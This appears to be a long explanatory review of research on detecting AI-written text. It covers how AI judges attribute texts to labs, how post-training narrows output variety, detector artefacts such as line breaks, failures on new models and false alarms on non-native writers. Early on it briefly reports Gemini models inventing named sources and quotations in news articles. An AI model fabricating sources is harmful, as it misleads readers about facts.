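The three best models described each large lab's style in mostly the same terms. They described GPT models as hedging claims, using aphorisms and pointing out missing information. They associated Claude models with dry wit, quiet endings and charitable treatment of opposing views. They associated Gemini models with stacked adjectives, clichés, and invented named sources and quotations in news articles. Such inventions are also a serious fault. But the detecting models also relied on punctuation, such as Claude's spaces around dashes and Gemini's mixture of curly and straight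 quotation marks. A copy editor could easily remove these clues, so some of the accuracy may depend on formatting rather than the writing.

The 98% figures are the share of texts from the three labs that the models recognised. When a model names one of those labs, it is much less likely to be right. The results imply that about 13 of the 34 writing models came from the three labs. If all of Gemini 4 Argon's mistakes were texts wrongly attributed to one of these labs, its attributions to them would be right only about 40% of the time.

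In many of the mistakes, the judging models named Claude. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to it. Fable 5.2 had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by the older Kimi K2.5, which makes it less likely that the judges named Claude simply because they did not recognise newer models. All three judges also found Claude's dry wit far more often in Kimi K3's texts than in those of earlier Kimi models. Desai and colleagues point to distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), which Anthropic has accused both companies of doing with Claude. The results are consistent with that accusation, but similar training data from other sources might also produce a similar style.

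In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Pangram reports that the internal representations of its detector, Pangram 3.3.2, cluster by model family, although the training labels did not name the model behind each text. The differences between families apparently helped the detector learn to separate human from machine text, or were at least hard to avoid learning in the process.

An AI judge may favour text from its own model family, but this preference is also separate from recognising a text's source. In these tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both rated Sol's stories as the more likely to be machine-written.

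### Exposure or ability

General-purpose models may have become good detectors because they have read far more machine text. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31% of the tokens in filtered web text from August 2026 were AI-generated. Alternatively, the models may have become better at analysing any text. The correlation of 0.94 with general capability cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the more capable models are mostly newer ones, whose training data also contains more machine text.

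In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, a blogger called n8programs tried to separate the two by showing old models a few examples. The test used 50 human passages and 50 machine-written mirrors of human passages from a data set that Pangram released. Each model had to answer in one word, with its reasoning switched off where possible. GPT-4, from 2023, was right 52% of the time, about as good as guessing. When the prompt included four labelled human passages and four labelled machine passages, its accuracy rose to 85%.

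Chance cannot explain an increase that large over 100 passages. GPT-4 could already use the differences between human and machine text, and mainly needed to be shown what to look for. Examples also narrowed the gap between newer models on a harder set of 1,526 passages, which another model had misjudged twice. Without examples, GPT-5.5 was 86.8% accurate and Claude Sonnet 4.6 72.9%. With eight human and eight machine examples, they reached 96.2% and 93.8%.

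n8programs concludes that exposure was the missing ingredient. (Pangram paid for the computing and its chief executive suggested the idea.) The experiment supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it. The examples came from the same data set as the test, so they may have taught GPT-4 the peculiarities of that data set as well as those of machine text. Nor do the examples remove every difference in ability. Given the same help as GPT-4, GPT-5.5 reached 99%.

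The attempts to name sources are further evidence that exposure matters. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2, which was better at everything else, named the exact model for one of 1,792 texts from the 2026 models. General ability evidently could not make up for never having read text labelled with a new model's name. But Opus 5.5 recognised the labs behind GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which both came out after it, so knowledge of a lab's older models carries over to its next ones.

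That carry-over has limits. In spring 2026, Pangram had to update its detector because it was labelling some text from new OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. A more direct test of exposure would compare two equally capable models, one of them trained only on text written before ChatGPT's release.

People seem to need exposure too, since the expert readers in Russell and colleagues' study often used chatbots. But a few examples helped GPT-4 much more than they helped the readers Clark and colleagues tried to train. Those readers judged text from a base model, which lacked a modern assistant's habits, so they may have had less to learn from their examples.

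## Post-training: a recognisable style and less variety

Leading commercial detectors flag most of what post-trained models write but little of what base models write. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same openings from human-written abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human-written continuation. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

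These detectors therefore mostly pick up habits that post-training adds, such as polished phrasing, hedging and regular structure, rather than a general mark of machine origin. Text from base models can still differ detectably from human writing, despite the low detection rates. The classifiers that Ippolito and colleagues trained on GPT-2's text usually recognised it, but Pangram's training examples come mostly from chatbots, so it has had little chance to learn what distinguishes base-model text.

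A comparison that used no detector supports the same conclusion. Anand and colleagues measured the length of the stretches in each continuation that also appeared word for word in a large collection of public text from before 2023. In all five genres, these stretches were longest in the human texts, shorter in texts from base models and shortest in texts from post-trained models.

The experiment covered open models writing in English. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to filter the base models' outputs for coherence, so the 9.2% applies only to their more coherent text. The post-trained models received a chat instruction, while the base models received only the opening. When three post-trained models also received only the opening, the gap in detection rates shrank, but Pangram and the other detectors still flagged their text 31 to 90 percentage points more often than that of the corresponding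 base models. Anand and colleagues could not say which part of post-training is responsible. Removing a single component of the internal activations made most models' text harder to detect, which suggests that part of the style has an identifiable source inside the network.

### How preference training narrows a model's answers

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward. A penalty limits how far it moves from its starting point. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the best possible outcome of this training:

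new probability of answer y ∝ old probability of y × exp[β r(y)],

where r(y) is the reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

Suppose a model can phrase an answer in ten equally good ways and uses each 10% of the time. Raters choose the first phrasing over any of the others 55% of the time and have no preference among the other nine. Reward models usually represent a 55% preference as a reward difference of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Each unit of β then multiplies the first phrasing's probability relative to each of the others by 55/45.

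| β | Share of answers that use the first phrasing |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 30 | 98% |

The raters' preference is as weak in the last row as in the first. Training maximises reward, and even a tiny advantage counts every time the model answers. A β of 20 is not extreme, since it corresponds to the penalty in a well-known 2023 experiment, described below, if the rewards there were on the same scale.

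The same arithmetic can turn a slight majority opinion among raters into near unanimity in the model. Dierking and colleagues tested a stronger version of this by training three models on only one side of questions about cultural values, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. The models soon took the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about areas of life that the training had left out. They also became worse at arguing the other side when explicitly told to. Mostly they could no longer recognise which answer matched the view they had been asked for, and further training on recognition alone restored much of the ability. Because the training was deliberately one-sided, the experiment shows that this pressure can narrow a model's opinions, but not how much it has done so in any commercial assistant.

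Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, can also narrow the model's output. If each question in the training data has only one example answer, a model that imitates the data perfectly will give that answer every time.

### Why one answer at a time hides the loss

Variety in this sense is a property of a set of answers, unlike the variation in surprisal that Basani and Chen measured within single essays. A judge who reads a single text can't see that variety is missing, just as they couldn't see that the model always used the same one of 1,000 good sentences.

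Suppose a town asks what to do with an empty shop, and there are 50 equally good ideas. People propose each one 2% of the time. A model proposes a repair café 80% of the time and spreads the other 20% evenly over the remaining 49 ideas. The model's answers are, on average, as good as the people's.

A judge can notice when two answers from the same source match, which happens 64% of the time for the model and 2% of the time for people. A judge who reads five answers and says "machine" whenever at least three of them match has a balanced accuracy of 97%.

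The loss also affects the town, which gets about 23 different ideas on average if 30 residents each think of one, but only about seven if they all ask the model. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions a familiar real case, the early discovery that ChatGPT seemed to tell only a handful of jokes, though any one of them could have come from a person.

A judge who already knows the model's favourite answer needs to see only one answer to make a useful guess. Flagging every answer that mentions a repair café correctly identifies 80% of the machine answers and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones, a balanced accuracy of 89%. This may be one reason why exposure to machine text helps both classifiers and readers. Known favourites might also help explain the gap between base and post-trained models, but Anand and colleagues did not measure variety across answers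 to the same prompt.

### Measuring variety

The simplest measures count distinct n-grams, or sequences of n words. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six two-word sequences, four of them distinct. "Time is a river" and "The hours flow like a stream" contain eight, all distinct, even though this pair expresses one idea and the first pair expresses two. These counts therefore measure variety of wording. A model with one memorised answer to each question can also score well if the count combines answers to different questions, as Hashimoto and colleagues point out.

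Measures of meaning usually rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. The average over all pairs of answers measures how similar the answers are, and 1 minus that average measures their variety. Another measure uses a classifier to count how often sentences from different answers contradict or imply each other.

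None of these requires any human text, so they can't show whether a model is less varied than people are. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, compare a set of machine texts with a set of human ones. Their measure, also called MAUVE, penalises a model both for writing what people would not write and for failing to write what people would. The calculation has four steps:

1. Turn every text in both sets into an embedding.
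2. Sort the embeddings into about 500 clusters of similar texts.
3. Work out what share of the human texts (P) and of the machine texts (Q) falls in each cluster.
4. Compare P and Q with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for values of λ between 0 and 1. Each mixture gives a point with the coordinates exp[−c KL(Q‖R)] and exp[−c KL(P‖R)], where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and c is a constant, usually 5. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points.

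MAUVE needs the mixtures because the divergence of P from Q is infinite whenever people write something the model never does. Suppose human texts fall equally into two clusters and the model's texts all fall into the first. An equal mixture of the two has 75% of its texts in the first cluster, which gives the point (0.24, 0.49). If P and Q were identical, every point would be (1, 1) and MAUVE would be 1.

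The largest GPT-2 had a MAUVE score of 0.94 with nucleus sampling, 0.88 with untruncated sampling, and 0.02 when it always picked the most likely token, which produces endless repetition. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling rule, MAUVE scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's judgements of how human-like the text was. But MAUVE groups text into 500 clusters, which is too coarse to reveal that nucleus sampling excludes rare words, and a detector can use their absence. MAUVE also gives higher scores to text that is closer to human text, so it could give a post-trained model a lower score for a style that readers prefer.

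### Splitting detectability into quality and variety

Hashimoto and colleagues used their measure HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) in the test that gave a classifier typicality ratings with and without the model's own probabilities. HUSE separates the part of a model's detectability that human readers can perceive from the part they can't. It uses the average rating from 20 crowdworkers in place of the unknown probability that people would write the text. On Reddit comments, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with how often a sentence occurred.

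Each text becomes a point on a plane, with its average rating on one axis and the model's log probability per word on the other. A simple classifier labels each point as human or machine according to its 16 nearest neighbours. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it runs from 0 for texts that are completely separable to 1 for texts that are indistinguishable. Repeating the exercise with the ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. The diversity score is

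HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

HUSE-D is 1 if adding the model's probabilities doesn't reduce the error. A larger reduction means that the model's texts differ more from human ones in a way that the readers missed, which Hashimoto and colleagues attribute to missing variety.

| | Headlines, temperature 1 | Headlines, temperature 0.7 | Chat replies, temperature 1 | Chat replies, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
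| HUSE-Q (quality) | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| HUSE-D (diversity) | 0.95 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| HUSE (overall) | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Raters thought the lower-temperature texts looked much better, but the classifier could separate them from human texts more easily. A headline about an American football team sacking its president shows why. The human editor's version, "NFL's Bills shake up front office", got the same typicality rating as the model's plainer one, 4.3. But the model gave the human headline an extremely low probability, because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to the people who had lost their jobs.

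Each HUSE score above comes from only 100 human and 100 machine texts. The method needs the probabilities with which the model produces its text, and developers of commercial assistants rarely provide these in full. It also measures quality only by how typical a sentence seems to crowdworkers.

### Evidence that post-training reduces variety

The β of 20 comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), one of the first systematic comparisons of post-training stages. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of any one post varied much less in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. The measure based on contradictions showed no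 meaningful difference, and neither did early tests on longer answers to general instructions, though the measures may be unsuitable for such answers.

Kirk and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty lowered variety further in their experiment, although the formula for RLHF implies that it should preserve variety by keeping the model closer to its starting point. Real training evidently doesn't reach the outcome that the formula describes, so the ten phrasings explain the direction of the pressure better than its exact effect.

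*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, April 2026) tracked variety through each stage of training in a newer model, Olmo 3. This is an open model with 7 billion parameters, and its developers released copies from every stage. The researchers compared 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. The table shows how much of the base model's variety of meaning remained.

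| Version | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | not used | not used | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety while learning to imitate the reasoning of just two other models. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model and recovered about 40% of the loss when it trained on answers from a wider range of sources. Preference training then removed much of the gain. Reinforcement learning slightly increased variety in one version and slightly reduced it in the other. Variety therefore doesn't fall at every step, and the breadth of the training data seems to matter at least as much as the method.

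RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, which fits the mechanism above, since reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions does not favour one correct phrasing over another. But RL-Zero's stories were no better than the base model's. An AI judge preferred the fully post-trained versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although those stories varied over 60% less in meaning.

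Counting distinct n-grams would not have revealed this loss of variety. For stories by the Think version, the length-adjusted count rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models use varied wording to express much the same content. Part of the rise in the count may be due to the sampling temperature of 0.6, since base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures.

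### Sameness within and between assistants

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that people would recover little variety by using several assistants, because different models give similar answers. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a page about wealth and self-help, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly answered that time is a river.

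These similarities are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Random pairs of answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer this only as a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sought a fairer comparison by taking pairs from the original study's data that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same format, but not all of it, because the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

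Schaeffer and colleagues' re-examination found the same favourite metaphor. They asked 15 more recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for 50 metaphors about time each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, so this figure exaggerates the problem. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, nobody can say whether the models' answers are less varied than people's or just repeat a human cliché. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers, but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

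Neither study compared the assistants with their base models, so neither shows that post-training caused the sameness. Shared training data could produce it too.

Researchers also disagree about whether users can restore the variety themselves. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes after training cannot solve the problem alone, but they tested only switching off the Think version's reasoning, so their result is weak evidence about other approaches. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, prompts such as one telling the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés made the answers' embeddings considerably more varied. Among the answers that a model could classify, the share giving the most common idea fell clearly, from 48% to about 35%. It is unclear whether the prompts also produced more ideas, because the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance,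 and many more answers became impossible to classify.

Developers can also change the training to make output more varied. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that changing the objective of supervised fine-tuning increases variety while keeping quality competitive. Dierking and colleagues propose that a developer specify how often each viewpoint should appear, then train the model to maximise reward within that constraint.

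### When less variety is a loss

For a question with one right answer, less variety may mean fewer mistakes. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base version of Olmo 3 was right in 56% of its attempts and the finished Think version in 93%. Some of the base model's variety came from its wrong answers, and losing that variety is an improvement.

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this benefit from real narrowing by remeasuring variety among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the lost variety was also missing among the correct answers. On a set of programming problems the figure was 38%, so most of the loss there came from removing errors. They also cite Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that preference-trained models were more varied than others when only high-quality outputs were counted. A base model may produce a wide range of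 texts of which few are good.

Less variety is a clearer loss when people want ideas or fiction, because the value of another answer depends on how much it differs from the ones they already have. It also misleads researchers who use a model to imitate a survey. If 55% of the public supports a policy, a model that gives the majority view every time produces believable individual answers but a survey with 100% support. For an ordinary user, a narrow default can be useful. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. Such a default does harm if the assistant can't adapt to what it learns about the user.

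Variety can help a model find the right answer even when there is only one. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 30% of its attempts, and a program can check each solution. With 16 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.7%. If the model makes essentially the same attempt 16 times, the chance stays close to 30%.

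## False alarms, misses and artefacts of test data

A detector can separate the human texts in a test from the machine texts without learning anything about how people or machines write. If every human text comes from one website and every machine text from one program, a trained classifier can learn to recognise the website. Kirichenko checked for this in a collection of 1,882 Russian documents, using a classifier whose only input was the name of each document's source. Its median AUC was 1.00, so it usually ranked the documents perfectly. But it usually labelled every human document from an unfamiliar source as machine-written.

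### Line breaks

Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, looked for similar artefacts in ten collections of scientific text that researchers use to test detectors. They gave a simple classifier four measurements that contain no information about words: how often a text has line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. Using these measurements, the classifier reached AUCs of 0.943, 0.996 and 0.997 on the three collections of abstracts from the preprint site arXiv.

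The human abstracts came from files that start a new line after about 76 characters, while the models' abstracts were single blocks of text. In two of the collections, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine abstracts. One of these collections came from a 2024 detection competition, where a program that only searched for double spaces would have been 99% accurate.

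In the other seven collections, removing the formatting differences barely changed how well a classifier that ignored individual words could separate human from machine text. In three of them, formatting was almost no help, but word choice separated the two almost perfectly, which is a real difference in style, at least between those people and those models.

A detector doesn't necessarily rely on an artefact just because it is in the data. To test whether detectors rely on layout, Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written texts the layout of the human texts in the same collection, leaving every letter and digit unchanged. As a control, they also gave the texts a typical machine layout. They tested three public detectors that had not been trained on these collections.

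The detector that relied most on layout was released with an early collection of ChatGPT answers. On the arXiv abstracts, the human layout reversed 42% to 58% of its correct verdicts on machine text, over and above the control. (The paper's summary gives 20% to 27%, but that range matches a different result, a fall of 0.20 to 0.27 in the detector's average score on a scale from 0 to 1.) The detector had originally recognised fewer than half of the machine abstracts, so the percentages are based on about 160 to 220 texts per collection. The average score of another detector, RADAR, hardly changed.

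One collection was a useful check because its layouts were the other way round, with line breaks in some machine texts and none in the human ones. Applying the machine layout there reversed 42% of the first detector's correct verdicts, while applying the human layout reversed only 8%. The detector was evidently treating line breaks as a sign of a human writer.

Normalising the format of the training texts improves a detector's scores on unrelated collections but lowers its scores on the collection it was trained on. Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on each arXiv collection and measured macro-F1, which is 1 for perfect labelling and 0.333 when a classifier gives every text in a balanced test the same label. Without normalisation, RoBERTa scored at least 0.995 on new texts from the same collection but 0.333 on four unrelated collections, so what it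 had learned did not transfer. With normalisation, its average score on the unrelated collections rose to 0.652, while its score on its own collection fell by about 0.22.

Across all ten collections, normalising narrowed the gap in scores between familiar and unfamiliar texts from 0.320 to 0.216. About 70% of that narrowing came from lower scores on familiar texts, so scores on unfamiliar texts improved only modestly. A second model, DeBERTa, could not use the line breaks because it discards them when it splits text into tokens. It scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the arXiv collections. Anyone comparing the two models' published scores would have concluded that RoBERTa was much better at detecting machine text.

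Similar problems arise outside benchmarks. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran detectors on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. When they removed headers, essay questions and leftover formatting codes, 2.7% of the labels changed, mostly from "AI" to something else. In Kirichenko's study, removing the bold markers from one document cut the estimated probability of machine authorship from at least 97% to at most 23%, although the text was otherwise identical. The software that prepared the text had treated the bold lines as headings, and without the markers it counted them as prose.

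### When the models change

A detector that relies on wording can fail when a new model words things differently. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own classifiers on scientific abstracts and on rewrites of them by 23 model versions, setting each classifier to flag 1% of human abstracts. A classifier trained on a version's own rewrites typically caught 99.9% of them. Classifiers trained only on the same company's earlier versions caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor. But they caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model Meta released in August 2026.

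Detectors can work well for several releases and then fail at the next one, rather than declining steadily as they age. They can also fail on older models. Classifiers trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. The more two versions differed in how often they used each word, the worse a classifier trained on one did at detecting the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85 across 253 pairs.

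An institution could try to cover every version at once by running all 23 classifiers and flagging any abstract that at least one of them flags. When Nakajima and Mizuno simulated this, it caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each added classifier brought more false alarms. A single classifier trained on rewrites from all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, and more training data did not solve the problem.

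Pangram also makes very few false alarms but misses many machine texts. Version 3.3.2 wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, and miss rates showed no clear trend by the models' release dates. Classifiers trained on older OpenAI models failed on GPT-5's text, but Pangram missed little of it. This suggests that no model version is hard to detect in itself, and that much depends on the detector's training data.

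Pangram's misses also varied by field, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 31.4% in the physical sciences, 33.4% in the life sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences. The health sciences figure comes from rewrites of only 40 papers. All four figures are for rewrites of human abstracts, which are harder to detect than text a model writes from scratch, and Pangram retired this version of its detector on 30 September 2026. The figures therefore don't measure how well its current detector finds machine text in general.

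### Imitating an author

A model's style also depends on what it is asked to write. Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and on passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models wrote from a plain prompt, no detector missed more than 1% of their passages. The table gives the share each detector missed when the models imitated one of the human writers.

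| Detector | Blogs | Fiction | Science | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 4% | 1% | 25% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 6% | 2% | 24% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 19% | 5% | 29% | 18% |

Each genre had 99 imitated passages, so small differences between detectors could be chance, but all three missed far more science than fiction.

GPTZero, like Pangram, flagged none of the 495 human passages. Originality.ai flagged 10% of the human fiction and about 1% of the human blogs and science. It also had the fewest misses in fiction and the most in science. Both patterns would be expected if Originality.ai gives fiction higher scores than science, whoever wrote it. If so, comparing its scores across genres would partly measure genre.

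### Writers of English as a second language

The best-known evidence of unfair false alarms comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on essays Chinese students wrote for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. One detector flagged nearly 98% of these essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), but the detectors rarely flagged those by native speakers. Liang and colleagues suggested that people writing in a second language use a narrower range of words and constructions, which lowers the perplexity of their text.

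Later results are mixed. Kirichenko cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which essays by learners of English were more likely to be labelled machine-written across 16 detectors. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), however, points out that the 2023 data set was small and that carefully developed detectors do not necessarily show the bias.

The admissions essays are good evidence that some current detectors have largely avoided the bias against non-native English writers found in 2023. Isley and colleagues measured false alarms on applications from the three years before ChatGPT's release, since nobody can be sure who wrote the later essays. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. The rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had submitted TOEFL or similar scores. If about half of the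 7,462 applications date from those years, GPTZero wrongly flagged only about 30 people, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference between groups, though a bias close to the size of the 2023 one would have been obvious. However, applicants to a competitive master's programme may write better English than the average TOEFL candidate.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested Liang and colleagues' explanation that weak English causes false alarms by making text predictable. They compared 135,389 documents by non-native writers before and after a native speaker edited each one for a company where one of the researchers works. The author and content stayed the same, so any change in a detector's score must have come from the editing. If the explanation is right, editing should have reduced false alarms, at least for detectors that measure predictability.

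On documents from before ChatGPT, however, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6% after editing. Simple measures of token probability also moved slightly towards "machine", but the false positive rate for MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. Professional editing may replace unusual phrasing with standard phrasing, which is easier for a language model to predict. These results don't refute the explanation for TOEFL essays, where a small vocabulary could matter more than odd phrasing, but better English does not reliably protect a writer from false alarms.

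Across the 13 detectors that Park and colleagues tried, false positive rates on the unedited documents ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a measure based on token ranks. These extremes are weak evidence for or against bias, because they converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold throughout. A detector that flags everything at that threshold might do better at another. Park and colleagues also had no documents by native writers for comparison.

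*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that the bias is hard to remove because trained classifiers, like likelihood scores, rely largely on how typical a text is. If so, a person who writes in a very typical way would score much like a machine. The low false positive rates on the admissions essays suggest that a detector can keep this problem small in practice.

### The conditions of writing

Detection results may differ between groups of writers partly because the groups were writing different things. A TOEFL essay answers a set question under exam conditions, while the native speakers' texts in the comparison were college essays, according to *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023). Kirichenko points out that fairness studies usually compare groups of people without controlling for such conditions.

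To isolate the effect of writing conditions, Kirichenko had four models write texts for 45 tasks under different briefs and scored the results in four ways: a style index, a trained classifier, average token probability and an AI judge's verdict. The same model wrote both texts in each comparison, so a change in score could not reflect a difference between human and machine authorship. Compared with a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief raised the style index by 3.3 points out of 100 and the classifier's estimated probability of machine authorship by 5 percentage points. The other two measures showed no clear change.

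A third brief asked for a less typically machine-like style. Compared with the neutral brief, it made the texts look slightly less machine-like on three measures but slightly more so in the AI judge's ratings. The index fell by 1.8 points, but without its formatting features it would have risen by 2.0. These effects were all small, but they show that different detectors can measure different things as "machine-like".

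Kirichenko's classifier had a median false positive rate of 6.6% on scientific prose and 1.3% on news, and in one of 18 tests it wrongly flagged 52% of the human-written scientific texts. All the formal academic writing in the collection was scientific, so the study cannot show whether formality or subject caused the difference.

### Texts with more than one author

Researchers don't agree on how a detector should classify text that a person and a model wrote together. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 64% of the abstracts that a model had revised. That is a false positive rate of 64% if those abstracts count as human-written, or a false negative rate of 36% if they count as machine-written.

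When a person and a model have both worked on a text, it is hard to say who wrote it, even with a complete record of how it was produced. The extent of the editing does not settle the question. The study treats these revisions as light editing, but the prompt asked the model to improve the prose, not just correct the grammar. A model can replace most of an author's words without changing the argument, or change one number and reverse the conclusion. Kirichenko cites an experiment by Baumler and colleagues (2026) in which 81 people edited text from a model. Their edits moved the text towards their own style, but it remained closer to the model's style than to what they wrote unaided.

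Studies also differ in what they count as AI text, which makes their results hard to compare. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, but it includes human text that a model has edited. Pangram, by contrast, is designed to ignore very light editing. When Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a successful detection, Pangram's miss rate on the imitations fell from 10.1% to 6.1%. In the admissions study, counting "mixed" verdicts and accepting less confident ones raised GPTZero's false positive rate per essay about tenfold.

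Flags on recent texts are also harder to interpret, because nobody may know how the texts were written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 14.9% of published abstracts from 2023 to 2025, ranging from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or Pangram may respond to the long, academic words that were associated with higher scores in that study. Pangram flagged none of the unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which suggests that vocabulary alone doesn't explain the difference. But among abstracts that a model had revised, it flagged 92.4% in theology and 73.7% in chemistry, so the field does seem to affect detection once a model has revised the text.

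### Why a correlation with quality can mislead

A detector's score can be related to quality across a set of texts even if it contains no information about the quality of any particular text. Suppose a company replaces its model halfway through a study that collects 500 answers from each version. The old version gets 20% of its answers wrong and the new one 10%. A detector flags 90% of the old version's answers and 20% of the new one's, but within each version it flags right and wrong answers at the same rate.

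| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the old version | 450 | 50 |
| Answers from the new version | 100 | 400 |
| Answers with an error | 100 | 50 |
| Share with an error | 18% | 11% |

The flagged answers contain errors more than one and a half times as often as the rest, but the flag does not help find errors within either version. If the detector had been better at catching the new version, the flagged answers would have looked more accurate than the rest. These differences in detection rate are realistic, since Pangram caught 93.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 20.2% of Muse-Glimmer's.

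Genre, format and editing can mislead in the same way. If science answers contain more errors than stories and also get lower scores, errors will seem to go with human-like writing. If software adds line breaks to one model's answers before they reach the detector, the score may reflect the software. Editing is especially hard to separate from quality because it is meant to improve a text. Park and colleagues did not measure quality, but if the professional editors did improve the documents, then Fast-DetectGPT's scores rose with quality and MAGE's fell. A researcher who used only one of these detectors could have concluded that better writing looks more machine-like or less, depending on the detector.

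The most direct remedy is to compare answers from the same model version to the same kind of prompt, in the same format and with the same history of editing. Where that is impossible, researchers can estimate a detector's errors separately for each group of texts. Visokay and colleagues did this for web pages, which they grouped by language, length and type of site. They estimated false alarms from pages from before 2022, when machine text was rare. An open version of Pangram made fewer false alarms than Binoculars on government and university sites but more on commercial ones. Misses are harder to estimate because this requires texts known to come from a machine, and a set of such texts can be out of date after a single new model release.

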